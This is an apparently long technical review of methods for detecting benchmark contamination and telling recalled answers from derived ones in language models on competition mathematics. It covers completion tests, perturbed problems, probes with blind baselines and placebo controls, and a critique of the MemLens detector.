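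In 2026, researchers gave the same set of easy competition problems to Google's Gemma 3 27B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, and applied this tool to each model's hidden state just before its answer began. Gemma answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems correctly. For those 45, the description included the answer 84% of the time but singled it out only 42% of the time. It hinted at a calculation that could have led to the answer in 76% of cases, but resembled a worked solution in only 16%. For the 78 problems Gemma got wrong, 14% of descriptions contained such a hint. One of the clearest descriptions, for a problem about the slope of a line through two points, gave the formula, a calculated value and the final answer.

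The describing model might have invented these descriptions by recovering the problem from the hidden state and guessing how someone would solve it. To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 make up descriptions from the problem statements alone. The best of ten made-up descriptions was as good as the real one for rebuilding the hidden state. The researchers also varied the price in a problem about buying cans of soup, and found that the rebuilding errors were larger than the differences between the versions' hidden states. A tool this imprecise can't reliably reveal intermediate results. The hints of calculation are therefore weak evidence of derivation, and the lack of a full solution in most descriptions isn't evidence of recall.

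### What the behavioural tests predict

Other tests look only at a model's answers and compare them across different versions of a problem. Google researchers did this in 2022 with Minerva, an early language model for mathematics. They changed the wording or numbers in problems it had solved and found little sign that it depended on memorised solutions. Later tests remove part of the problem, leave out the written reasoning, or compare results on old and new problems.

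The AIME problem shows what these tests can distinguish. Suppose three models all answer 70 immediately. One has stored the problem and its answer but can't work it out without writing. Another has never seen the problem but can work it out internally. The third has stored the problem and its answer and can also work it out internally.

| Test | Stored, can't compute | Never seen, can compute | Stored, can compute |
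|---|---|---|---|
| Show only "Find the sum of all integer bases $b>9$ for which" | Supplies the missing numerals, $17_b$ and $97_b$ | Makes up a different condition | Supplies the missing numerals |
| Reword the problem but keep its numbers | 70, if it recognises the problem | 70 | 70 |
| Change $97_b$ to $87_b$ and allow no reasoning | 70 or another wrong answer | 42 | 42 |
| Compare similar old and fresh problems, with no reasoning | Right only on old ones | Equally accurate on both | Equally accurate on both |

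The third model is the difficult case. Its correct answer of 42 to the changed problem shows that it can do the calculation, but it might still have used the stored 70 for the original. A wrong answer can be more revealing. If a model answers 70 to the changed problem, recall is the natural explanation, because 70 is correct only for the original.

### Completing a problem from its opening words

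Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a problem and counted how often they reproduced the rest word for word, and how often their continuation contained the right answer. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of 54.6% of them and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, Qwen reproduced none and answered 2% correctly. It had therefore seen much of MATH-500 in training, since a general skill at guessing how problems continue would have worked on the newer problems too.

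When a model completes the text of a problem from its opening words, that is evidence of contamination, but not evidence that the model recalled the answer. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B received only "For how many positive integers $n>1$ is". It added the missing condition, that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and then wrote a solution ending in the correct answer, 7. The condition holds exactly when $n$ divides 24, and 24 has seven divisors greater than 1, so the model could easily have worked out the answer once it had recalled the question.

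Given the first 80% of each AIME 2024 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 17 of the 30 but answered only four correctly. It also answered four correctly when given the whole problem, and four when given just the first 40%. The correct answers at 40% suggest recall, because an opening that short usually leaves out information needed for the solution. But the model could have recalled the rest of the question and then solved it.

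The completion test can suggest contamination where there is none, and it can also miss contamination. Given 80% of the text of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, which appeared after its release, probably because contest problems often end in standard phrases. Given 60%, it completed none. Qwen3-4B-Base completed 21.8% of MATH-500 problems from 60% of the text, while Qwen3-4B, which Alibaba made by training that model further, completed only 5.2%. The further training can't have removed the problems from the earlier data, so a low completion rate doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated.

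Qwen3-4B-Base is also the model Yuan and colleagues started from. Given 60% of a problem's text, it completed the rest for 34% of AMC problems and five of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Some of the problems they used to study miracle steps were therefore almost certainly contaminated. This makes recall a more credible explanation for their result, but it doesn't establish that the miracle steps came from stored answers.

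Wu and colleagues used contamination to explain why reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen's MATH-500 score, even though such rewards don't depend on whether an answer is right. When they trained the model on newly generated arithmetic instead, only correct rewards brought steady gains. They concluded that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers. But the two sets differ in the kind of answer they require as well as in whether the model had seen them, since the arithmetic problems have answers such as 8586.00036544592. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the chat format. Before any of this training, the model scored 51% on MATH-500 with the format and 72% without it.

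### Changing the wording and the numbers

Rewording makes a problem harder to recognise without making it harder to solve. Translation is an extreme form of rewording, and Liu and colleagues tested models on the same 250 grade-school problems in 11 languages. Without written reasoning, the largest model got about 20% right in English, French and Chinese. If it was recalling the answers, it had either recognised the problems across languages or seen the translations too. It did much worse in Swahili, but that could be because it failed to recognise the problems or because it failed to understand them. Liu and colleagues report some memorisation, but conclude that internal reasoning is still evident in widely used languages.

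Changing the numbers is a stronger test, because it changes the answer. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combines this test with a ban on written reasoning. The researchers start an open model's response with "The final answer is:" and an opening bracket, so that it has to continue with the answer, and they instruct closed models to write only the answer. They compare results on the original problems with results on versions that have new wording and new numbers of similar size but require the same steps. If a model does much better on the originals, they take this as a sign of contamination.

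Besides accuracy, Lan and colleagues measure the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. For an answer made of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_K$ and a prompt $\hat{x}$, this is

$$P_{\text{all}} = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} P(t_k \mid \hat{x}, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})\right)^{1/K}.$$

The root keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens. Suppose a model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and then 0 a probability of 0.9. Its score for 70 is $\sqrt{0.6\times0.9}\approx0.73$. If it gives each digit of 42 a probability of 0.3 on the changed problem, its score for 42 is 0.30 and the gap is 0.43. Because the method averages these scores over a whole benchmark, it can detect a gap even where the model's top answer is wrong on both versions of a problem.

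Written reasoning can hide this gap, because a model that works through the problem may get both versions right. Lan and colleagues found that accuracy on contaminated and clean problems differed more as they removed more of the reasoning. Their method also works for contamination by reworded copies, which the completion test tends to miss. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of each MATH problem, at least one of 16 continuations contained the right answer for 38.6% of the original problems but only 19.1% of the paraphrased ones.

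The comparison depends on the two versions being equally hard, and a small change can make one harder than the other. Changing $97_b$ to $87_b$ replaces 56, which has two divisors above 16, with 49, which has one, so the new problem has one base to find instead of two. Random differences like this should roughly cancel out over a whole benchmark, but the new versions could also be systematically harder to solve without written reasoning, because people who write contest problems often choose numbers that work out neatly and the replacements may not. A model would then do better on the originals even if it had never seen them.

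Lan and colleagues interpret equal performance on both versions as a sign that the benchmark is clean. That is reasonable if the model can't solve the problems internally, but the third model in the table would also do equally well on both. As models get better at calculating without written reasoning, the performance gap will shrink even if they have stored every answer, so the test is least useful for the strongest models.

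### Old contests and new ones

Testing a model on new problems avoids the need to rewrite old ones. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 200 AIME problems from 1983–2024 and the 30 from 2025, which appeared after the model's training data ended. They stopped each attempt at 10,000 tokens, often before the model had finished reasoning. Of these unfinished attempts, 5 of the 76 on old problems (6.6%) were right, and none of the 19 on new problems were. They suggest that the model had partly memorised some of the old answers.

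The numbers are too small to support that. If the true rate on new problems were also 6.6%, the chance of getting none right in 19 attempts would be

$$(1-0.066)^{19}\approx 0.27.$$

The attempts were not immediate answers either. A model can derive the right answer within 10,000 tokens and then get stuck checking it. In an earlier run on the old problems, 18.2% of unfinished attempts at the first five problems of each contest were right, but none of the 41 unfinished attempts at the last five, the hardest, was. One would expect this pattern from unfinished derivation, whereas stored answers should help on hard problems too. The published breakdown doesn't quite add up to that run's overall rate of 11.5%.

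Overall accuracy differed more, at 58.5% on the old problems and 36.7% on the new ones. When the model finished, it was right 90.3% of the time on old problems and 11 times out of 11 on new ones. Oladri and colleagues take this as evidence that memorisation wasn't the main reason for its success. They attribute the lower overall accuracy to the model finishing less often on the new problems, which may have been harder. But recall could also affect whether a model finishes. A model that reaches a number it has stored as the answer might stop there, while one without that memory might keep checking. Comparing only finished attempts would then miss part of the benefit of having seen the problem.

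### Labels for training a probe

A probe needs a label for each problem, so a verdict on a whole benchmark isn't enough. If a model completes a problem from 60% of its text, that is strong evidence that the problem was in the training data, because none of the models that Wu and colleagues tested did so for any AIME 2025 problem. Failure is only weak evidence that the problem was absent. Publication dates reliably identify fresh problems but don't show whether an old one was in the data. For a probe that detects contamination, completed problems are therefore good positive labels and fresh problems are good negative ones.

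Labels for recall are harder to get. Changing the numbers while allowing no written reasoning comes closest, provided that each problem has several changed versions. For problem $i$ with $m$ versions, the useful quantity is

$$r_i = P(\text{right at once}\mid\text{original}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}P(\text{right at once}\mid\text{version } j).$$

A model that gets the original right 90% of the time and averages 20% on ten changed versions has an $r_i$ of 0.7. With only one changed version, an unlucky choice of numbers could produce the same gap. A high $r_i$ on a problem that the model can also complete from its opening is good evidence of recall.

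For examples of derivation, researchers could use fresh problems that the model answers correctly at once. Every example, recalled or derived, would then be an immediate correct answer, so the probe couldn't succeed just by telling right answers from wrong ones. But small open models, whose hidden states are the easiest to study, give few immediate correct answers to fresh problems at AIME level. Easier contests or larger open models would provide more examples.

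## What must a probe rule out before it counts as detecting recall?

A probe trained on fresh problems and on problems that a model can complete from their opening words would probably separate the two groups well. A high AUC could reflect exposure, but it could also come from other differences between the groups: the seen problems are older, they may be easier, and the model probably answers more of them correctly.

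### Topic, style and date

Contest problems often use the current year as a number. If 10 of 30 fresh problems contain the number 2025 and none of the older ones do, a probe that detects only this number, and scores all other problems alike, separates the two groups with an AUC of $\tfrac13+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\approx0.67$ without detecting recall. Changes in topic and wording over the years can also help a probe distinguish fresh problems from older ones.

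Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how well such clues work on eight datasets that other researchers had used to evaluate membership inference, the task of telling whether a text was in a model's training data. For each dataset, they built a "blind" classifier, which sees the texts but never uses the model. On all eight, the blind classifier beat the best published method that did use the model.

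One of these datasets, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 as its seen texts and pages from after the start of 2023 as its unseen texts. When each method was allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the unseen texts, the best published method identified 43.2% of the seen ones. Checking the dates mentioned in each text identified 52.3%, and a classifier using word counts identified 94.7%.

A shorter time gap reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Das and colleagues compared research papers from February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month, or a formatting tag from a conference with a March deadline. A blind word list still slightly beat the best published method, although both identified fewer than 3% of the seen papers at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

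### Difficulty and coming success

Even if two sets of problems look alike, one may be harder. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that linear probes on a model's activations, taken before it starts to answer, can predict how difficult people find a question. If 80% of the seen problems are easy and only 30% of the fresh ones are, a probe that detects only whether a problem is easy separates the two sets with an AUC of 0.75.

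Matching the two sets for difficulty leaves a related problem, because a model's hidden states can contain information about whether it will succeed. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on hidden states taken after a model had read a question but before it wrote anything. The probes predicted whether the answer would be correct, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia questions also worked on other sets of factual questions.

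Contamination raises accuracy, so a probe that predicts whether the model will answer correctly will tend to separate problems seen in training from fresh ones. If a model gets 90% of the seen problems right and 50% of equally hard fresh ones, such a probe can reach an AUC of 0.70. This result reflects only the difference in accuracy, which researchers could have measured without a probe, and doesn't explain what caused it. Comparing only problems that the model answers correctly removes the accuracy difference, although the model may still be more confident about some of them.

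### What the probe can learn by itself

A hidden state may contain 4,096 numbers while a study may have only 200 problems, so a linear probe can almost always fit any labels on its training problems, including random ones. Researchers therefore test probes on held-out problems, but a powerful probe can sometimes do well on those too, even if the model doesn't represent the property in any useful way.

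Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for whether a probe is memorising its labels. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

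A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's real-task score is therefore much weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo represents parts of speech, because the network could learn almost any labelling of words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this design. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which may make it too unlike the real task for a useful comparison.

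In a study of mathematics problems, a repeated problem is the equivalent of a repeated word. If ten rewordings of the AIME problem with the answer 70 are split between the training and test sets, a probe can learn to recognise the problem and give it whatever label it had in training. Keeping all ten in the same set prevents this. Accuracy on random labels should then be about 50%, and consistently higher accuracy suggests a leak between the two sets.

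### Removing what the probe found

A probe can pass all these checks and still detect something that the model doesn't use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing a property from the hidden states and measuring how the model's output changed. If a probe has weights $w$, the basic step is

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w,$$

which removes the part of $h$ that the probe reads. Take the toy probe from earlier, with $w=(2,-1)$, and the hidden states $(1.0,0.2)$ and $(0.1,0.6)$. They become $(0.28,0.56)$ and $(0.26,0.52)$, and $w\cdot h'$ is 0 for both, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. Another probe might still find the property in a different direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe after each removal and repeated the step until probes did hardly better than always choosing the commonest label.

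"Amnesic Probing" tested whether BERT uses the properties that probes detect by removing each property from the model's representations. BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy when the words were visible in its input. Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered accuracy to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. The model was therefore using that information, or something closely tied to it. A probe identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing that property did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across six properties, the probes' accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property lowered BERT's accuracy.

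A test that removes directions from a model's representations needs a control that removes the same number of random directions. Removing grammatical relations between words meant removing 738 directions, which cut accuracy to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions cut it to 12.3%, so most of the damage would have happened whatever the directions encoded.

Removing a direction can also remove properties correlated with it. If the direction for "seen" partly encodes "easy", removing it might make the model worse at easy problems in general. The result would be evidence of recall if accuracy fell on seen problems without a similar drop on equally hard fresh ones, and if it fell more than it does after removing a random direction.

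### An early probe for training data

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, trained a probe to detect whether a text had been in a model's training data. They took a set of texts the model had not seen and trained a copy of the model on a random half. They then trained a linear probe on the copy's hidden states to distinguish the two halves, and applied it to the original model. The labels are reliable, but the method assumes that brief extra training affects hidden states in the same way as the original training.

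On WikiMIA, with the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, the probe's AUC was 69.8, compared with 65.5 for the best method without a probe and 50 for guessing. Liu and colleagues had split the probe's own training texts at random, so the probe had little opportunity to learn about dates directly. But it may have learned to detect how much information Pythia had about a subject. Pythia's training data could include many other texts about an event from 2016, even if it did not include the Wikipedia page, but it could not include any about an event from 2023.

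The prompt makes it more likely that the probe detects the model's judgment of whether a text is true rather than its recall of the text. The prompt presented each text as a statement and ended with "Is the above statement correct? Answer:", and the probe read the hidden state at the last token. On a set of research abstracts, this prompt gave an AUC of 59.2, compared with 54.3 for the text alone. The improvement might come from better detection of recall or from the model assessing whether the statement was true.

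Liu and colleagues also tested the probe where the two sets were more comparable. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter model from *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023), which had deliberately been trained on test sets. The probe's AUC was 54.0 for a set of medical questions inserted once and 51.9 for everyday-knowledge questions inserted twice, both far below 69.8. With about 800 seen and 800 unseen items in each test, guessing would usually give an AUC within 2.8 points of 50, so 51.9 is consistent with guessing but 54.0 is too high.

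### Making the two sets exchangeable

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, argues that no statistical correction can make up for a badly chosen comparison set. The suspect items and the comparison items must be exchangeable, meaning that if there had been no contamination, nobody could do better than chance at telling the two sets apart by their text alone. Braun gives three ways to achieve this.

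Random injection is the only exact method. Before training, a developer randomly splits a pool of items, adds one half to the training data and withholds the other. Magar and Schwartz did this with BERT, but only someone who controls the training can use this method.

A commissioned twin is a new problem set written to match an old one. GSM1k, for example, matches the grade-school problems of GSM8K on human solve rate, number of steps and size of answers. The match is only approximate, so researchers should check it with a blind classifier.

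The third method uses a held-out part of the training corpus. The Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on, has a validation portion drawn from the same sources. This works where those sources stayed stable, but the text in some parts of the Pile changes over time.

Competition mathematics fits none of these easily. Old and new AIME problems differ in date, writing a convincing twin would require skilled problem setters, and contests don't withhold a random half of their problems. Braun acknowledges that most benchmarks have no exchangeable twin, so the method can't yet be used on them.

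### Reading before the answer

Braun also requires researchers to read hidden states at the end of the question, before the answer appears. If the input includes an answer such as "70", the later layers can reflect how well it fits the question. A probe could then separate an easier set from a harder one even without contamination. If the sets are equally hard but the model has stored answers to one of them, the probe may detect that the model does better on that set, which is the effect researchers were using the probe to explain.

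Reading the model's activations earlier helps, but Braun's rule doesn't fully solve the problem, because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predicted success from the question alone. Comparing only correctly answered problems is still worthwhile.

### Comparing layers

One way to allow for differences in the text is to subtract the accuracy of a control classifier that uses only the text and other information unrelated to memory. Braun tested this on simulated hidden states with no contamination, subtracting the control's accuracy from the probe's best accuracy at any layer. At a threshold that should give false alarms 5% of the time, the actual rate was 3% with 96 control features and 99% with 1,200.

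This happened because the control classifier had more features to weigh but the same number of items, which made it harder to fit and lowered its accuracy from 65% to 57%. The probe's lead grew even though the hidden states had not changed. A researcher who added more controls to be thorough would almost always find contamination.

Braun's alternative compares layers with each other:

$$T_{\text{adj}}=\sum_{\ell} w_\ell\left(\text{BA}_\ell-\text{BA}^{\text{plc}}_\ell\right),\qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell=0.$$

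Here $\text{BA}_\ell$ is the probe's balanced accuracy at layer $\ell$, meaning its average accuracy on the two sets. Because the weights $w_\ell$ add up to zero, subtracting the same control accuracy from every layer doesn't change the result. The second term, $\text{BA}^{\text{plc}}_\ell$, is a placebo, the accuracy of a probe trained to separate two groups of unseen items whose texts differ about as much as those of the main sets.

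Suppose the probe's accuracy is 0.60 at an early layer, 0.66 at a middle layer and 0.70 at a late layer, and the weights are −1, 0 and 1. The weighted sum is 0.10, which is the rise in accuracy from the early layer to the late one. If the placebo's accuracies are 0.60, 0.63 and 0.65, differences in the text alone account for a rise of 0.05, and $T_{\text{adj}}$ is the remaining 0.05. In one simulation where text differences became easier to decode in later layers, adjusting for the placebo cut the false-alarm rate from 0.72 to 0.05.

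This design could miss a trace of memory confined to the middle layers, because it would cancel out with weights like these. The placebo also depends on choosing a text feature that captures how the main sets differ, and a poor choice made the test less sensitive in Braun's simulations.

Braun then ran the test on Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. On WikiMIA, the probe's results looked positive, but Braun gave no verdict because a blind classifier was about 86% accurate. Four comparisons between the training and validation portions of the Pile found nothing, as expected, since Pythia had seen most of those texts about once.

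### The result that disappeared

The most demanding test used the contaminated models from Oren and colleagues, who had inserted a random part of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, into the training data. Because the selection was random, the remaining items formed an exchangeable comparison set. A blind classifier was right only about 51% of the time. Braun tested models that had seen the inserted items 7 or 50 times, and let the probe read either the question or the full record.

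Braun shuffled the "seen" and "unseen" labels many times and refitted the probe to obtain a p-value, the chance of a result at least this large if there is no real effect. Braun at first treated the placebo as exact, but it depends on how the unseen items are split. Across repeated splits, its random variation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled results. The last column includes this variation.

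| Copies in training | Text read | p with placebo treated as exact | p with placebo's variance included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |

A rough calculation shows why the one significant result lost its significance. Its p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to about 2.43 standard deviations above its expected value. In that comparison, the placebo's standard deviation was 1.31 times that of the shuffled results, so the combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{1+1.31^2}\approx1.65$ times that of the shuffled results alone. The result is then only $2.43/1.65\approx1.47$ standard deviations above its expected value, which gives a p-value of about 0.07.

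The apparent signal was also doubtful because it came from the model with seven copies, even though fifty copies should leave a stronger trace. For that model, the two ways of reading the same items also gave effects in opposite directions. Braun concludes that the test detected no contamination in any of the four comparisons, although all the models had trained on the items.

### How many copies leave a trace?

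The models may have stored something despite the null result. A different test, from Oren and colleagues, compares the probability a model gives to a test file in its published order with the probability it gives to shuffled versions. A model that hasn't seen the file should not consistently give the published order a higher probability. The test gave p-values near zero for sets inserted into the training data ten or more times, and it sometimes detected a set inserted only twice. But it combines evidence from a whole file and detects memory of the order, whereas Braun looked for a general sign of familiarity in the hidden states for individual items.

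A linear probe can also miss information that the model represents nonlinearly. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* describes such a case in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, when it was set to reason at length. In predicting whether the model would succeed, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.64 and a small neural network had an AUC of 0.76.

The number of times a model must see an item before its memory of that item is detectable depends on the model, its training and the detection method. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted test items into training text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, choosing the number for each item at random. They then tried to detect the inserted items from the probabilities that the trained models gave to the items' tokens. For MMLU questions in an 8-billion-parameter model, one of the best methods had an AUC of 0.58 after one copy, 0.73 after four, 0.94 after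 16 and 0.99 after 64. These methods don't use probes, but the results suggest that a probe might also find little after a single copy.

The same number of copies left a weaker trace when the training text was five times as large. When Wei and colleagues inserted items only during the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer showed signs of having memorised them. The number of copies in a training set is therefore a poor guide to what the model remembers. A null result could mean that the probe missed the memory or that none remained.

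A model can have a detectable memory of a problem without recalling the answer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, put between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set into the training data of small models. A single copy made the models better at predicting the text of the reference solutions. But up to about ten copies, their accuracy on the problems stayed close to that of uncontaminated models, and it jumped to nearly 100% only at around 100 copies. At the low copy counts, a perfect detector of contamination would have flagged many problems that the model couldn't answer from memory.

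When Schaeffer and colleagues changed the wording or the numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero, so the models had stored particular texts rather than a method. The largest model had only 344 million parameters and could solve almost no MATH problems by itself. In Hubble, larger models memorised items after fewer copies, so the threshold of about 100 copies shouldn't be applied to a current model.

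To be useful, a null result needs a detection floor, the smallest number of copies of an item in the training data that the probe would reliably have found. Braun proposes measuring this floor by training models on items with known numbers of copies, but has not yet done so. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) takes a similar approach with Hubble, using about 4,000 of its inserted items to calibrate predictors of memorisation.

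Chance is also harder to rule out with fewer problems. With 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen problems, a probe that is only guessing will usually have a balanced accuracy within 2.2 points of 50%. With 30 of each, the number of problems in one year's two AIME papers, that margin grows to almost 13 points. A study that small would usually fail to distinguish a probe with a true accuracy of 60% from guessing.

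### A checklist for probe studies

These checks apply to any study of this kind, including tests of MemLens and of claims that a single direction separates reasoning from recall. The first seven test whether a probe detects contamination, and the eighth tests whether the model uses the information the probe found.

1. Train a blind classifier on the text alone and report its accuracy first. If it can separate the sets, don't interpret the probe's score as evidence of memory.
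2. Match the sets for difficulty, and compare only problems that the model answers correctly.
3. Read the hidden states before the answer appears, with a prompt that doesn't ask the model to judge the text.
4. Keep all versions of a problem on the same side of the split between training and test, and choose the layer without looking at the test results.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with random labels and check that accuracy falls to chance.
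6. Run a placebo comparison between two groups of unseen problems, and include its random variation in the p-value.
7. Test the probe on items with known numbers of copies, and report the smallest number it can reliably detect.
8. Remove the direction that the probe reads. Check that accuracy falls more on seen problems than on equally hard fresh ones, and more than it does after removing random directions.

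## Can a probe separate competition problems a model has seen from new ones?

In September 2025, He and colleagues introduced MemLens, a detector that tries to tell seen problems from new ones using a model's hidden states. They reasoned that a model needs less computation to retrieve an answer than to work one out, so a memorised answer should appear in earlier layers. On one model, MemLens flagged 95.6% of the problems they labelled as seen and 5.6% of those they labelled as new. But the two groups of problems also differed in subject, type of answer, and how often the model got them right, so these figures don't measure how well MemLens detects memorisation.

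### How MemLens works

The model receives a problem followed by the word "Answer:", and MemLens reads the hidden states at the position where the answer would begin. The model has not written any reasoning yet, so this is close to a direct-answer test, except that MemLens examines the hidden states instead of the reply.

MemLens uses the digits-only version of the logit lens. If $p_\ell(t)$ is the probability that the lens gives token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $V_d$ is the set of tokens for the digit $d$, that digit's share is

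$$q_\ell(d)=\frac{\sum_{t\in V_d}p_\ell(t)}{\sum_{j=0}^{9}\sum_{t\in V_j}p_\ell(t)}.$$

Two further numbers summarise how settled the choice of digit is. They are the entropy $H_\ell$, which is 0 if one digit has the whole share and about 2.30 if all ten are equal, and the top confidence $m_\ell$:

$$H_\ell=-\sum_{d=0}^{9}q_\ell(d)\log q_\ell(d),\qquad m_\ell=\max_d q_\ell(d).$$

For example, a model with only two layers working on the AIME problem with the answer 70 might give the digits 7, 4 and 1 shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 after the first layer, and 0.9, 0.1 and 0 after the second. The entropy would fall from 1.09 to 0.33 and the top confidence would rise from 0.4 to 0.9. MemLens also records the change in each number from one layer to the next, here +0.5 for the digit 7, −0.76 for the entropy and +0.5 for the top confidence. The ten digit shares, the entropy, the top confidence and their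 twelve changes make 24 channels.

A small convolutional network then classifies the problem as seen or new. It slides filters three layers wide along the stack, applying them to all 24 channels, and averages their outputs over all the layers. Before this step, He and colleagues rescale every channel of every problem to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the layers. A digit whose share goes from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.6 then becomes identical to one whose share goes from 0.01 to 0.02 to 0.06. The classifier can therefore use how confidence rises and falls with depth but not how high it is, even though He and colleagues describe memorised answers as ones the model reaches early "with high confidence".

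### Which problems counted as seen

For three Qwen models, the "contaminated" group consists of problems from AIME 1983–2024 and MATH-500 for which the model's answer exactly matched the reference answer. The "clean" group comes from AIME 2025, Minerva Math and LiveMathBench, which He and colleagues say appeared after the models. For Llama 3.1 8B, they moved MATH-500 to the clean group for the same reason.

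Several of these dates are wrong. Google's *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) introduced the Minerva Math problems years before any of the four models came out, and Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) used them as a test. LiveMathBench, from *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024), came out after Qwen2.5 but before Qwen3. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, so that contest took place before the model's release. The MATH-500 problems come from a collection published in 2021, three years before Llama 3.1.

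A model can fail to memorize a problem that was available. For the older models, most of the clean labels are probably right. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each of the 272 Minerva Math problems, and it completed only one. Llama completed few of the MATH-500 problems in the same study.

The contaminated labels are less reliable. He and colleagues label a problem as contaminated if it is old and the model answers it correctly, but a problem that the model worked out for itself also meets both conditions. In the same test by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of MATH-500 problems and four of the 30 from AIME 2024, while Llama completed none of the 30. The test didn't include older AIME problems, which Llama may know better.

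The two groups also differ in content. Minerva Math consists of undergraduate science problems from courses at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on subjects such as solid-state chemistry and special relativity. Of its 272 answers, 81 are symbolic expressions, whereas AIME answers are always whole numbers. A blind classifier could separate many of the problems by vocabulary alone, which is why Braun rejects comparisons between sources as well as between dates. The study by He and colleagues reports no blind classifier.

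The difference in answers could affect the digit channels directly. If a model predicts that an answer will begin with a letter or a fraction command, it gives the digits very little probability. MemLens rescales the digit probabilities to total 100%, so the curves for such a problem may be mostly noise, while those for an AIME problem show real differences in probability between digits. A classifier could then separate the groups by the kind of answer the model predicts.

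### Detection rates and false alarms

He and colleagues also tested altered versions of the problems. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reword each problem, translate it into French, or make small changes to its language, while keeping all the numbers. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of contaminated problems that a method flagged, and the second is the percentage of clean problems that it flagged by mistake. The four methods compared with MemLens flag a problem if the model answers it correctly (exact answer), can fill in the missing answer (slot filling), assigns the right answer an unusually high probability (perplexity), or gives similar replies when asked repeatedly (output distribution).

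| Version | MemLens | Exact answer | Slot filling | Perplexity | Output distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6 / 5.6 | 100.0 / 11.6 | 92.7 / 14.5 | 87.6 / 1.1 | 64.7 / 28.0 |
| Reworded | 63.1 / 2.2 | 16.7 / 3.7 | 21.3 / 15.0 | 29.2 / 0.4 | 62.6 / 45.3 |
| French | 20.0 / 1.5 | 12.2 / 2.6 | 3.6 / 0.0 | 10.8 / 0.7 | 26.4 / 16.5 |
| Small changes | 60.1 / 1.5 | 15.8 / 3.0 | 17.7 / 14.6 | 19.0 / 0.0 | 58.9 / 39.3 |

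How far one can trust a flag depends on how common contamination is. In a test of 1,000 problems of which 10% are contaminated, MemLens would flag about 96 of the 100 contaminated problems and 50 of the 900 clean ones. The share of flagged problems that are really contaminated is

$$\frac{0.10\times0.956}{0.10\times0.956+0.90\times0.056}\approx 65\%.$$

The same calculation gives 90% for perplexity, because it raises few false alarms. On the original wording, perplexity had a lower false-alarm rate than MemLens for three of the four models, although He and colleagues write that MemLens has the lowest rates. The exception was Qwen3-8B, where perplexity wrongly flagged 39.7% of clean problems and MemLens 14.8%.

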